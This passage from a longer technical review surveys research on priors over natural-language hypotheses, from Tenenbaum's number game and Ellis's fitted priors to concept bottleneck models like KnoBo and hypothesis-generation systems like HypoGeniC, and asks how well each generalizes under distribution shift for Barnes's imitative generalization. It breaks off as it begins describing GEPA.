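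To predict whether a new number belongs, Tenenbaum's model averages over all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. Its predictions explained 91% of the variance in people's ratings, while a version that used only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood explained 47%. This result bears on whether Z* should be a single best guess. After seeing only the number 16, people hedge between several concepts, and a single text could reproduce their answers only if it expressed that uncertainty.

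### Four things called a prior

Researchers in this area use the word "prior" for at least four different quantities:

- The probability that a language model gives a sentence. This depends on wording as well as meaning. "Powers of two" and "numbers you get by repeatedly doubling one" describe the same set but have different probabilities.
- The tendency of a proposer to write some hypotheses more often than others. If it never writes "powers of two except 32", that hypothesis effectively has a prior of zero, even if nobody chose to exclude it.
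- A fit to how people generalize. Researchers adjust the prior until the resulting predictions match people's answers, including their wrong ones.
- What people endorse on reflection. This is the human-endorsed prior that imitative generalization calls for.

Other human contributions are easy to confuse with judgments of plausibility. In *Hypothesis Search*, for example, a person chose among GPT-4's rules by judging how well they fit the data.

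### Learning a prior from people's answers

Kevin Ellis, a computer scientist at Cornell University, built a system that learns a prior over sentences from human data. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* describes how it plays the number game:

1. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, reads the examples and completes a sentence that begins "The number is". It does this many times, typically 50 to 100, and the system removes duplicates.
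2. Codex translates each sentence C into a Python program, which a computer runs on the numbers 1 to 100 to find the members of C.
3. The system weights each sentence by its prior times its likelihood.
4. The predicted probability that a new number belongs is the combined weight of the sentences that include it, as a share of the total.

The likelihood is Tenenbaum's with a small allowance, ε, for examples that are just random numbers:

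p(X | C) = (1 − ε) · 1[X ∈ C] / |C| + ε / 100

The bracket equals 1 if X belongs to C and 0 otherwise. The prior is:

p_θ(C) ∝ exp(θ · φ(C))

Here φ(C) is a list of 384 numbers that a small pretrained network computes from the sentence, and θ contains one adjustable weight for each number. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar lists, so what the system learns about one sentence carries over to others like it.

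Ellis fits θ to records of which examples people saw, which new item x they judged, and the average judgment r, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure maximizes:

Σ [ r log p_θ(x) + (1 − r) log(1 − p_θ(x)) ]

where p_θ(x) is the system's predicted probability that x belongs. The people who supplied these data never rated a hypothesis. They answered questions about numbers, and the procedure works backwards to a prior that would explain their answers. Barnes's scheme, on the other hand, asks people about the text itself.

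For the number game, Ellis used the ratings of Tenenbaum's eight participants on eight sets of examples. A second dataset covered 1,596 people learning 112 logical concepts. They saw small batches of coloured shapes, guessed which ones were "wudsy", and then learned the right answers. Some concepts, such as being the largest blue object, depended on the other shapes in the batch.

The untuned prior was the probability that CodeGen, a small open-source language model, assigns to each sentence. In the number game, this prior fit people's ratings reasonably well, and the fitted prior came very close to them. Fitting the prior was critical on the logical concepts, where the fitted system explained 81% of the variation in people's responses. The untuned prior was too sensitive to syntax there. Each logical concept can be worded in many ways, and the probability a language model assigns to one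 wording is weak evidence of whether people find the rule plausible.

Ellis measured the 81% on data not used for fitting, but these data were a second sequence of examples for the same concepts, judged by different people. For the number game, Ellis held out individual ratings. Ellis tested only two new concepts, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour", on 16 new participants. With the prior learned from the old data, the system correctly predicted that people would learn the majority colour after two batches. It predicted four batches for the least common colour, and people needed three. This is some evidence that the prior carries over to new concepts, but both of these concepts were easy.

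Ellis also tried fitting the prior to the correct answers instead of people's answers, which made the system slightly more accurate than people but a worse match for them. The two versions differ partly because people make mistakes. In one case the correct rule was that an object is blue and the largest of all the objects, but both people and the system seem to have learned "the largest of the blue objects". People shown the correct rule might well reject their first guess, and then the prior fitted to their answers would differ from the one they endorse.

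The result also depends on which sentences the proposer tends to write. In principle, the system should divide each sentence's weight by the probability that the proposer writes it, so that common phrases gain no advantage. Ellis couldn't get these probabilities from GPT-4, which proposed the logical concepts, so he removed duplicates instead. In the number game, where both methods were possible, removing duplicates worked slightly better. Neither method can give any weight to a concept that the proposer never writes.

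### Human answers that no prior explains

A larger experiment suggests that a prior captures only part of how people generalize. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, used yes-or-no answers to 255 sets of examples from the number game. They kept 51 sets for testing and compared several models by how well their predictions correlated with people's answers:

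| Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Tenenbaum's model with its hand-written prior | 0.66 |
| The same model with a fitted prior for each hypothesis | 0.67 |
| The same model with fitted priors and likelihoods | 0.78 |
| A neural network trained to copy Tenenbaum's model, then tuned on people's answers | 0.81 |

Fitting the prior alone barely helped by one measure, and it slightly lowered the probability assigned to the actual answers compared with the hand-written prior. This doesn't contradict Ellis's result, because he compared his fitted prior with a language model's raw probabilities, whereas Lake and colleagues started from a prior that a psychologist had designed for this game. They also had to estimate more than 5,000 separate probabilities from 178 sets of examples, without Ellis's way of sharing information between similar sentences.

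When the examples are 66 and 78, Tenenbaum's model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. People mostly miss "multiples of 6" or find it less compelling. The tuned network's predictions match "even numbers" at 0.46. They also partly match "ending in 6", which Tenenbaum's model rules out under any prior because 78 does not end in 6.

These results suggest that a prior fitted to people's behaviour is a poor substitute for one they endorse. A system that imitated people's answers perfectly would also reproduce answers based on rules that the examples refute, even though most people would presumably drop such a rule once someone pointed out the 78. Imitative generalization partly protects against this because it scores how well a text fits the data separately from how plausible it is.

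People also differ from one another, so anyone who fits a "human prior" has to decide which people to fit it to. In another task, Lake and colleagues tuned a network to imitate adults aged 18 to 21 and adults aged 60 to 87 as they learned to sort objects into two categories. After the first block of trials, the share of cases best explained by a rule about a single feature rose from 2% to 17% when the network imitated the younger adults, but only to 5% when it imitated the older ones.

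### Short rules and good experiments

Another way to deal with an odd exception is to test it. A player who suspects "powers of two except 32" could ask whether the program accepts 32. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij et al., 2024) presents a system that chooses such tests. The system plays a version of Zendo, a game in which a hidden rule divides arrangements of coloured blocks into good and bad. The player sees one good arrangement, builds seven more and learns whether each is good, then judges eight new ones.

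The system keeps a small pool of rules in plain English. After each experiment, GPT-4 Turbo revises the rules that fit worst, and the system weights each rule by its fit and its prior. To choose the next experiment, the language model suggests several arrangements, and the system calculates the expected change in the rules' probabilities from testing each one. An arrangement is very informative if it is good under half the rules in the pool, and gives no information if it is good under all of them.

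The researchers wrote the prior by hand. A rule's prior is inversely proportional to its word count, so a four-word rule is twice as probable as an eight-word rule. Preferring simple rules is sensible, but word count is a crude measure of plausibility. In the number game, this prior would favor "powers of two" (three words) over "powers of two except 32" (five words) by a factor of 5/3, or 1.67. The likelihood favors the second rule by a factor of 1.85, so the rule with the odd exception would still be slightly more probable. Squaring the word count would reverse this, but when Piriyakulkij and colleagues tried that in Zendo, the pool filled up with mostly short rules.

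| Player | Correct out of 8 | Log-likelihood of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.26 | |
| Language model alone | 4.60 | |
| System with strict rules | 6.55 | −5,210 |
| System with fuzzy rules | 5.35 | −1,479 |

A strict rule allows no exceptions, whereas a fuzzy rule allows them at a rate the system estimates. With strict rules, the system beat people but was a poor description of how they played. With fuzzy rules, it came close to human accuracy and predicted individual answers better than an earlier model fitted directly to human data (−1,539). The system therefore became more human-like mainly because of its likelihood and the way it revised rules one experiment at a time. The experiment didn't measure people's prior.

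The researchers also told the proposer not to suggest negative rules, such as "there is no green block", and found that this made the system more accurate and more like people. This instruction works as a prior, although it isn't in the formula.

Choosing informative experiments mattered a great deal. With strict rules, the system scored 6.55 when it used the calculation to choose experiments, 5.84 when it chose them at random and 4.72 when the language model chose them. When the system used the calculation to pick from ten candidates, random candidates worked as well as the language model's suggestions. For imitative generalization, this suggests collecting labels where plausible hypotheses predict different ones, for instance by looking for a husky on grass. This only helps where someone can supply the label, and the scheme assumes that people often can't do so for the target data.

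### Using a language model as the prior

A fitted prior needs human data for each kind of hypothesis, and a word count doesn't reflect any knowledge of the subject. Researchers have also taken priors from medical textbooks, and language models might fill the gap too, since they have learned much of what people believe. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* with a system called BC-LLM. It predicts an outcome from the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the note mention the patient smoking?" A language model writes the questions and answers them for each case, and a simple regression turns the answers into a prediction.

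The system improves its list by dropping one question at a time and asking for replacements. If the language model saw none of the data, it would suggest many irrelevant questions. If it saw all of them, there would be nothing left with which to check its suggestions. BC-LLM therefore splits the data at random, usually in half. The language model suggests questions based on a summary of one part, S, and the system checks them on the rest. In the basic version, it accepts a new question with probability:

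α = min{1, P(other labels | labels in S, new list) / P(other labels | labels in S, old list)}

The system always accepts a question that predicts the other labels better. A question that makes the labels half as probable still has a 50% chance of being accepted, which keeps the search from settling too early. The prior doesn't appear in this formula because it already affects which questions the language model suggests. Of the four quantities above, this prior is mainly a proposer's tendency, although the fuller version of the method also has the model state a probability for each candidate.

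Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search converges on the questions that predict best as the data grow, even if the language model's prior is poor or inconsistent. This is reassuring if the model might have false beliefs, but it also means that a good prior eventually stops mattering. In the husky example, the snow rule wins if it fits slightly better and there are enough photographs. The proof also assumes that all the data come from the same distribution, which imitative generalization can't assume.

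With GPT-4o mini as the language model, BC-LLM worked well when the training and test data came from the same distribution. On 37 tasks of telling related bird species apart, it was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.8% for a model built on features people had chosen and labelled, although the uncertainty ranges overlap considerably. The researchers did not tell the language model that the labels were bird species, so it could not simply recall field-guide descriptions. In another test, they simulated outcomes from five facts in patients' notes, such as smoking and unemployment. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcomes as well as a model that had been told which five facts to use.

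To help a hospital predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted, BC-LLM added questions based on clinical notes to an existing model. People judged the questions only after the search, when four clinicians rated how predictive each one seemed, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), without knowing which method had produced it. BC-LLM's questions averaged 2.5, and those of the other methods averaged 2.1 or less. The clinicians also noticed that some questions concerned things the hospital could change, such as whether staff had scheduled a follow-up appointment.

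Of the evidence in this group of experiments, these ratings come closest to people directly judging how plausible hypotheses are. They suggest that a language model can propose questions that experts find sensible. But there were only four raters, and their ratings didn't affect which questions the system kept.

### Do models and people find the same things plausible?

Recent work gives some idea of how well language models already match people's plausibility judgments, before any of the training that Barnes proposes.

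Language models match human plausibility judgments well for simple events. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that language models' internal representations reflect human judgments of how plausible an event is. In *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026), every model tested gave ordinary sentences a higher probability than implausible sentences that differed only slightly. Results were less consistent when the researchers added a context that should make a strange sentence acceptable, such as an unusual protagonist or an unrealistic scenario. This could be a problem for judging a long Z, where the plausibility of one claim often depends on the others.

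*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) used a harder test, with Turkish sentences in which a description could apply to either of two people and only knowledge of the world indicated which reading made more sense. Plausibility guided people's choices but did not reliably guide the probabilities the models gave to the two readings. All of these experiments examine the probability or internal representation of a sentence about an event, so they don't test whether a model can judge how believable a general rule is.

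Researchers can also ask a model to state its prior. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) looked at exaggerations, such as saying that a kettle cost a million dollars. To interpret one, a listener needs to know roughly what such things usually cost and how people feel about the price. The models' own interpretations were not very human-like. But when the researchers put the models' stated priors into a separate Bayesian formula, the formula's predictions had a correlation above 0.9 with human judgments. The models had roughly the right priors but failed to apply them consistently.

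*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a related inconsistency. The researchers told each model that one of two people, a man and a woman, was a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimated how likely each person was to be the doctor, then estimated again after being told that one of them had performed surgery. The researchers compared the second estimate with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own stated numbers, and they report a mismatch like the one found in people.

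Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives the man a 60% chance of being the doctor and thinks a doctor is ten times as likely as a nurse to perform surgery. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person who operated is the doctor is 94% if it was the man and 87% if it was the woman. Someone might sincerely give the first two numbers and still reject the difference between the last two. It is then unclear which judgment they would endorse on reflection, and a system that learned only from their stated priors would keep the difference without checking.

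Both studies offer some support for the division of labour in imitative generalization. If models and people state reasonable priors but combine them badly with evidence, it makes sense to collect the prior and the likelihood separately and combine them with a formula.

In the number game itself, a language model seemed to use hardly any prior. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's o1-mini on the same 255 sets of examples. With a single example, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a mathematical property. To find out why, the researchers removed parts of Tenenbaum's model and measured how far each version's predictions diverged from the answers, with lower values meaning a closer match:

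| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, best fit | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Single hypothesis with the highest posterior | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Single hypothesis with the highest likelihood, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version without a prior matched o1-mini best and people worst. Leaving out the prior would also make "only 2, 8, 16 and 64" the winner in the earlier example. But o1-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

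In the broadest recent comparison of models with people, *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments that psychologists had run on people, covering topics such as causation, blame and concept learning. The best model's average answers explained 59% of the variation in people's answers on text experiments. Random halves of the participants predicted each other much better, at about 93%. When the researchers reran 15 experiments with new participants, the new answers matched the original ones more closely than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did (84% against 62%).

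Larger models' judgments were closer to people's, but progress was much slower than in mathematics or coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that training works best where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for questions such as who deserves blame. It can't check plausibility either, so better reasoning alone may not give a model people's prior. The models in this comparison had no special training on these judgments, but Barnes's scheme would provide it, and the success of the tuned network in the number game suggests it would help.

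### Plausibility after an argument

Endorsement on reflection is harder to measure than a first impression, because people need a chance to change their minds. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) did something close to this. People rated how plausible an answer to a question was, from "impossible" to "very likely". Some saw only the question and the answer, while others also read an argument for the answer's plausibility, an argument against it, or both. The arguments, written by a language model, shifted the ratings given by both people and language models.

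When people judge long or technical texts with the help of AI systems, a change in someone's rating doesn't show whether an argument helped them notice something they had missed or fluent writing persuaded them of something false. This is a difficulty for a scheme that relies on their ratings. The obvious safeguard is to show people both sides, as in the debates that Barnes suggested. That protects them only if good arguments tend to beat bad ones, and questions about plausibility usually have no right answer to check this against.

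## Predicting on data unlike the training data

Collecting a prior from people is meant to give correct answers where a cue that worked on the labelled data fails, as when the husky stands on grass. Researchers have tested written hypotheses under distribution shift in two ways. Some build a misleading cue into the training data and reverse it in the test data. Others take test data from a different source, without knowing which cues will fail there.

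### X-rays with a reversed confounder

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built ten medical image datasets, each with two classes and one confounder, a background factor that correlates with the label but is irrelevant to its meaning. They reversed this correlation in the test images. In one set of chest X-rays, the training images of one lung condition come from patients of one sex and those of another condition from patients of the other sex, while the test images have the opposite pairing. The other confounders include age, race, skin colour and hospital. A classifier that recognizes the confounder fits such training data as well as one that recognizes the disease, so only a prior can favour the one that recognizes the disease.

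Yang and colleagues argue that standard image networks lack a suitable prior for medical images. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on the outputs of networks with random weights. On everyday photographs, the classifier averaged 30.7% with the better of two network designs and 16.0% with raw pixels. On X-rays, the same design scored 50.6%, slightly worse than raw pixels at 53.2%. The design's built-in prior evidently helps with everyday photographs but not with X-rays.

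### From written questions to a diagnosis

Their remedy, KnoBo, is a concept bottleneck model. Such a model scores each image on a list of named concepts, then predicts the label from those scores alone. KnoBo does this in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads medical documents and writes yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there lung opacity?" Each question has to concern something visible in the image and must not name the disease. New questions serve as search terms for more documents, and the researchers keep the 150 questions that a computer can answer most accurately from images.
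2. For each question, Flan-T5 reads 2,000 clinical reports on other X-rays and marks which ones imply "yes". A small classifier learns from these marks to estimate the probability of "yes" from the image.
3. A linear layer learns from the labelled data how much weight each of the 150 probabilities should have for each diagnosis.
4. A language model states in advance whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis, and training penalizes weights that disagree.

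If w is the weight connecting a concept to a diagnosis and s is the expected sign (+1 or −1), the penalty is the average over all such pairs of:

|tanh(w) − s|

The tanh function squeezes the weight into the range from −1 to 1. If the expected sign is +1, a weight of 2 gets a penalty of only 0.04, while a weight of −2 gets a penalty of 1.96. The fitted weight can still have the opposite sign if that improves the fit to the data enough to outweigh the penalty.

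Yang and colleagues write their objective as the sum of the logarithms of the prior on the list of concepts, the prior on the weights, and the probability of the labels given both. This has the same form as Barnes's score, with the concepts and weights together as Z. But the program never calculates the prior on the concepts, which consists of GPT-4's tendency to write some questions and not others. Despite the paper's title, the main results use questions drawn from research articles in the PubMed database, not from textbooks. Small trained classifiers, not people, answer the questions about each image.

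### What the bottleneck gains and loses

The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Same" means that the confounder is linked to the label as it was in training, and "reversed" means that the link is flipped. "Ordinary" refers to ten other datasets that the researchers split at random.

| Model | X-ray, same | X-ray, reversed | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, same | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
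| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Concepts plus an unrestricted classifier (PCBM-h) | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

Guessing would get 50% on the reversed tests, so the fine-tuned network's 17% on X-rays means that it mostly followed the confounder. KnoBo did far better on average, but its X-ray scores varied widely with the confounder that was reversed. It scored 79.0% for race and 78.6% for sex, but only 52.3% when the confounder was which of two collections the X-ray came from, 45.3% for the patient's position and 38.8% for age. On those last three tests, KnoBo was about as good as guessing, or worse, though the fine-tuned network scored only between 0.1% and 3.2%. KnoBo's clearest success was with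 skin lesions from two hospitals, where it got 77.5% and the fine-tuned network got 10.0%.

KnoBo is less accurate while the confounder still holds, as expected of a model that relies on it less. The losses on ordinary data matter more. On ordinary X-rays, KnoBo beats the fine-tuned network and comes within two points of the best alternative, but on skin lesions it falls 6.2 points behind the fine-tuned network. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to the material used in step 2. They had no clinical reports for skin images, so they had a version of GPT-4 that accepts images describe 56,590 of them, and trained the concept classifiers on those descriptions.

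PCBM-h uses the same concepts as KnoBo and adds an unrestricted classifier to capture whatever the concepts miss. When the confounder is reversed, it does no better than the linear classifier that uses no concepts. PCBM-h also scores the concepts more crudely than KnoBo does, which may explain part of the failure. Still, the result suggests that letting a network fill the gaps in a written hypothesis is risky, because the network can learn the shortcut from the same training data and bring it back.

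### Written concepts that carry the shortcut

A concept written in plain language can still describe the confounder. Two medical students reviewed 300 of the questions that Yang and colleagues had generated from various sources. They marked some as irrelevant to diagnosis, including "Is the lesion located on the surface of extremities?" and one about lesions on the face and scalp. Body location is the confounder in one of the skin datasets, where one class has lesions on the head and the other has lesions on the limbs. KnoBo's reversed score on that dataset was 58.8%, its lowest on skin images. The two questions may explain the low score, though they may not have been in the list used to get it. If they were, a person reading the list could have removed them, but the sign penalty could not, because it lets a concept count for or against a diagnosis and has no value for "irrelevant".

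Deleting a misleading concept helps only if the model has learned another way to recognize the object. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) repeats an earlier test in which most training photographs of beds also contain cats, while the test photographs contain dogs. When the researchers deleted the concept "cat" from a linear bottleneck, its accuracy on beds fell to zero. Any person would have approved the deletion, but the model had recognized beds entirely by the cats and was left with no rule for them.

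A concept's name may also misdescribe what the model detects. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), every odd digit in the training images is green, and in the test images every even digit is green. All the bottleneck models failed, including the paper's own, whose structure is meant to separate colour from whether a digit is odd. The part that turns images into concepts had learned the false link between colour and oddness. When the researchers replaced the model's guess about which digit was in the image with the correct digit, the paper's own model reached about 90%. So its rule for classifying digits as odd or even was mostly sound, and the fault lay in applying it to images. Barnes raises the same kind of worry about a snow detector labelled "husky".

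*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) adds that the outcome depends on whether the concepts cover everything the task needs. When the training photographs of birds contained a misleading correlation, its new design was more robust if the list of concepts was incomplete, but an older type of bottleneck did better if the list was complete and nobody corrected the concepts by hand. A written Z for a hard subject would probably be incomplete, so results from complete lists may be too optimistic.

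### A bank of competing hypotheses

KnoBo takes its concepts from medical documents and learns only their weights from the labelled images. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, instead have a language model generate hypotheses from labelled examples. Their method, HypoGeniC, must choose which hypotheses to test further. This resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays between slot machines that have paid well and rarely tried machines that might pay better.

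The language model reads ten examples and writes a first bank of hypotheses. For each further training example, it makes a separate prediction with each of the hypotheses that currently rank highest. Every hypothesis has a reward:

reward = (share of its predictions that were right) + 0.5 × √(ln t / n)

Here n is the number of examples the hypothesis has been tried on and t is the number of training examples so far. Suppose that after 100 examples one hypothesis has been right 56 times out of 80, and a newer one has been right 6 times out of 10. The first has a reward of 0.70 + 0.12 = 0.82 and the second 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94, so the newer one ranks higher despite its lower accuracy. If the newer one is still right 60% of the time after 40 tries, its bonus (the second term) shrinks to about 0.17 and it ranks below the first.

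When too many hypotheses get an example wrong, the example goes into a separate pool. Once the pool holds ten examples, the language model writes new hypotheses to account for those examples, and the bank keeps the 3 or 20 hypotheses with the highest rewards. The reward contains no term for plausibility, so a hypothesis about a spurious cue stays in the bank as long as the cue predicts the labels.

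Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of using the finished bank of hypotheses. The model can apply only the most accurate hypothesis, or it can select the relevant ones and combine their predictions in a vote weighted by training accuracy. It can also read each hypothesis alongside training examples that the hypothesis got right, and choose the one whose examples look most like the new case.

### Hotel reviews from other websites

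The test of distribution shift used fake hotel reviews. The training reviews covered 20 hotels in Chicago, and the new ones came from other websites and covered four cities. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa and Llama-2-7B as classifiers. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Method | Labelled reviews | Original source | New sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 200 | 84.0 | 73.0 |
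| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 91.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 200 | 88.7 | 78.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 92.3 | 88.7 |
| Claude 2.1, few-shot prompt | 3 | 51.0 | 41.7 |
| Claude 2.1, most accurate hypothesis | up to 200 | 67.3 | 71.7 |
| Claude 2.1, vote among hypotheses | up to 200 | 68.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude 2.1, hypotheses shown with examples | up to 200 | 70.0 | 68.3 |

The trained classifiers lost accuracy on the new reviews, while two of the three ways of applying hypotheses gained. Zhou and colleagues stress that the best hypothesis result, 74.7%, beat RoBERTa's 73.0%. But with 300 test reviews, each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the 1.7-point lead could easily be chance. The 74.7% is also the highest of several methods' scores on these same reviews. Llama-2-7B still beat the hypotheses when trained on the same number of labelled reviews,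 and with 1,000 it was ahead by 14 points. The hypotheses' accuracy was more stable under this shift, but the classifiers had started from a much higher level.

The comparison with few-shot prompting favors HypoGeniC, which could learn from 200 examples while the prompt contained only three. Including all 200 in the prompt would have been fairer, though they would not have fit in the context window of some models at the time.

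The last row of the table may matter more for imitative generalization than the comparison with RoBERTa. The model's accuracy on the new reviews fell when it saw training examples in the same prompt as the hypotheses. Accuracy also fell for Mixtral (63.0% to 54.7%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (55.7% to 51.7%). Both gained 3.4 points when they applied only their most accurate hypothesis, without examples. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the old examples influenced the answers even though the prompt told the model to rely on the hypothesis it chose. These results are a small piece of evidence for Barnes's choice to give the reader Z and withhold D.

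### Newer tests on new sources

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of test into a benchmark with seven real tasks, each with test data from the original source and a different one. Hypotheses drawn from data beat both zero-shot and few-shot prompting, and they worked best when the model also used findings from research papers. The benchmark also has artificial tasks, which measure how often a method finds the true rules. The best method found 93.8% of them in the simplest settings, but this fell to 38.8% as the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by adding noise, irrelevant features and rules that combine several conditions.

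Sengupta and colleagues tested ExperiGen on five of the real tasks and a separate one about tweets. ExperiGen is the 2026 system whose agents run statistical tests on their own hypotheses. The table shows accuracy on data from new sources, with GPT-4o making the predictions.

| Task | ExperiGen | HypoGeniC | Three examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 85.2 | 77.7 | 75.8 | 69.4 |
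| Headlines that get more clicks | 66.5 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 64.9 |
| Posts that show mental stress | 80.8 | 67.2 | 81.6 | 68.2 |
| AI-written text | 85.0 | 84.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Persuasive arguments | 91.2 | 89.0 | 80.5 | 81.9 |
| More persuasive tweet of two | 66.1 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 56.4 |

ExperiGen has the highest score on five of the six tasks. HypoGeniC compares less favorably than it did in 2024, since GPT-4o with no hypotheses or examples did better than HypoGeniC on the headlines and stress tasks.

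Sengupta and colleagues also report a trained classifier's accuracy on both sources, but only for the tweets. A fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters scored 80.9% on the original source and 77.3% on the new one, while ExperiGen scored 67.0% and 66.1%. The written hypotheses lost less accuracy but were still 11 points behind on the new source. The shift was too mild to erase the trained model's lead, as with Llama-2-7B on the hotel reviews. The lead vanished in Yang and colleagues' tests because they had completely reversed the cue. Which result is the better guide depends on how badly the shortcuts fail in the cases people care about.

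Hypotheses written from one-sided data can also fail badly, as the rule about "I ask unanimous consent" did. It had looked reliable because 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority.

### What the model may already know

A model that applies a hypothesis to new data may also be drawing on its own knowledge of the task. If so, good accuracy on the new data is only weak evidence for the hypothesis as written. This may apply to the hotel reviews, because other researchers published the original reviews in 2011 and those from the other websites in 2013, long before anyone trained these models. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for using such models in research, shows that a test of whether a model's hypotheses generalize is valid only if the test material was not in the model's training data.

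Zhou and colleagues reply that the models did poorly without hypotheses, so they can't have memorized the answers. This is reasonable for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 50.0%, but less so for Claude 2.1, which scored 31.0% with neither hypotheses nor examples, far below chance. Many of Claude's outputs may not have counted as valid answers, or it may have partly told the two kinds of review apart but swapped the labels. In the second case, reversing every answer would have scored up to 69%, about the same as its best single hypothesis, and the hypothesis would have added little beyond which label went with which kind of review.

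Accuracy also seems to depend on which model applies the hypotheses. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57.3% on the original reviews with its own best hypothesis, but Claude 2.1 scored 75.3% with hypotheses that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. Claude 2.1 may have understood the hypotheses better or known more about fake reviews, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

A better control is to have the model write hypotheses without any data. Sengupta and colleagues did this on two datasets, giving ExperiGen's proposer only a description of the data's format. Accuracy on new sources fell from 65.2% to 58.6% on one dataset and from 85.1% to 65.3% on the other. The data therefore contributed something beyond the model's prior knowledge, though not much on the first dataset. Human readers provide another control. In the small study of fake reviews and AI-written stories, people scored only a little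 above chance without the hypotheses, so prior knowledge can't explain their improvement with the hypotheses.

In KnoBo, GPT-4 never saw the labelled images, and its questions restate what doctors already know. When it wrote them without retrieving any documents, the average of the same and reversed scores was 72.9% on X-rays, compared with 74.3% for questions from PubMed. On skin lesions it was 78.4%, compared with 78.3%. These results show that existing human knowledge can make a classifier rely less on some shortcuts. Imitative generalization also has to find a text about things people don't yet understand, which these experiments don't test.

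### Restricted features or approved text

The other confound is that a bottleneck limits which features a classifier can use. Almost any limit that happens to exclude the shortcut would help, whether or not people approved of what remained. Yang and colleagues' comparisons narrow this down somewhat:

- The number of features is not the explanation. When they gave KnoBo a random selection of concepts and a linear classifier an equal number of random visual features, KnoBo did better.
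- Training on the concepts can help without a bottleneck. They fine-tuned an image network on the same answers to the medical questions, then let an ordinary linear classifier use any of its features. On reversed X-rays this scored 55.1%, close to KnoBo's 58.8%, although it did worse on ordinary X-rays (67.0% against 73.1%). On reversed skin images it reached only 59.1%, well short of KnoBo's 70.5%.
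- Concepts in words are not sufficient. LaBo, an older method, has GPT-4 write candidate concepts and keeps those that work best on the training data, confounder included. It scored 34.8% on reversed X-rays. (Like PCBM-h, it scores the concepts more crudely than KnoBo does.)

The expected signs, which came from a language model, are the part of KnoBo most like a judgment of plausibility. Removing them lowered KnoBo's overall score, an average over the confounded and ordinary datasets, from 73.7 to 71.7 on X-rays and from 78.2 to 78.1 on skin lesions. The two medical students rated the concepts only afterwards, so their ratings could not have caused the robustness. The ratings also varied too little to predict it, since every list scored between 3.67 and 3.93 out of 4 for relevance.

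A method that writes no hypotheses can also be robust. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) train a model of whole examples from each class, then assign a new example to the class under which it is most probable. An ordinary classifier can rely on just the feature that separates the classes most easily, while this one has to model all the features. It achieved the best results so far on five standard image and text benchmarks for distribution shift, and the researchers did not have to know which correlations were spurious. But its predictions still depend on the network's inductive biases, which need not match what people meant by the label.

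To isolate the effect of human approval, an experiment would need to compare a list of concepts that people endorse with one that they reject. The two lists would have to fit the training data equally well, and their concepts would have to be equally easy for a computer to recognize. If the endorsed list did better once the shortcut reversed, people's approval would have predicted something that the training data could not. The closest experiments delete bad instructions from a model's prompt and measure how its accuracy changes.

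## Improving a model by rewriting its instructions and removing the bad ones

Prompt optimization improves a model's results by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. Everything learned is written in the instructions, so a person can delete a sentence, rerun the model and see how the results change.

By 2020, researchers were generating variants of a prompt automatically, for example by translating it into another language and back. In 2022, others found that a language model could often write the instruction connecting a few example inputs and outputs, a task they called instruction induction. Automatic prompt engineering followed within months. In this method, a model writes many candidate instructions, and a program scores each by how well a model does with it and keeps the best. Later methods, including Berman's system for ARC puzzles, rewrite the best candidates over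 many rounds. All of these methods write and test texts much as imitative generalization does, but they optimize only the score.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced one of the strongest methods of this kind. It works as follows:

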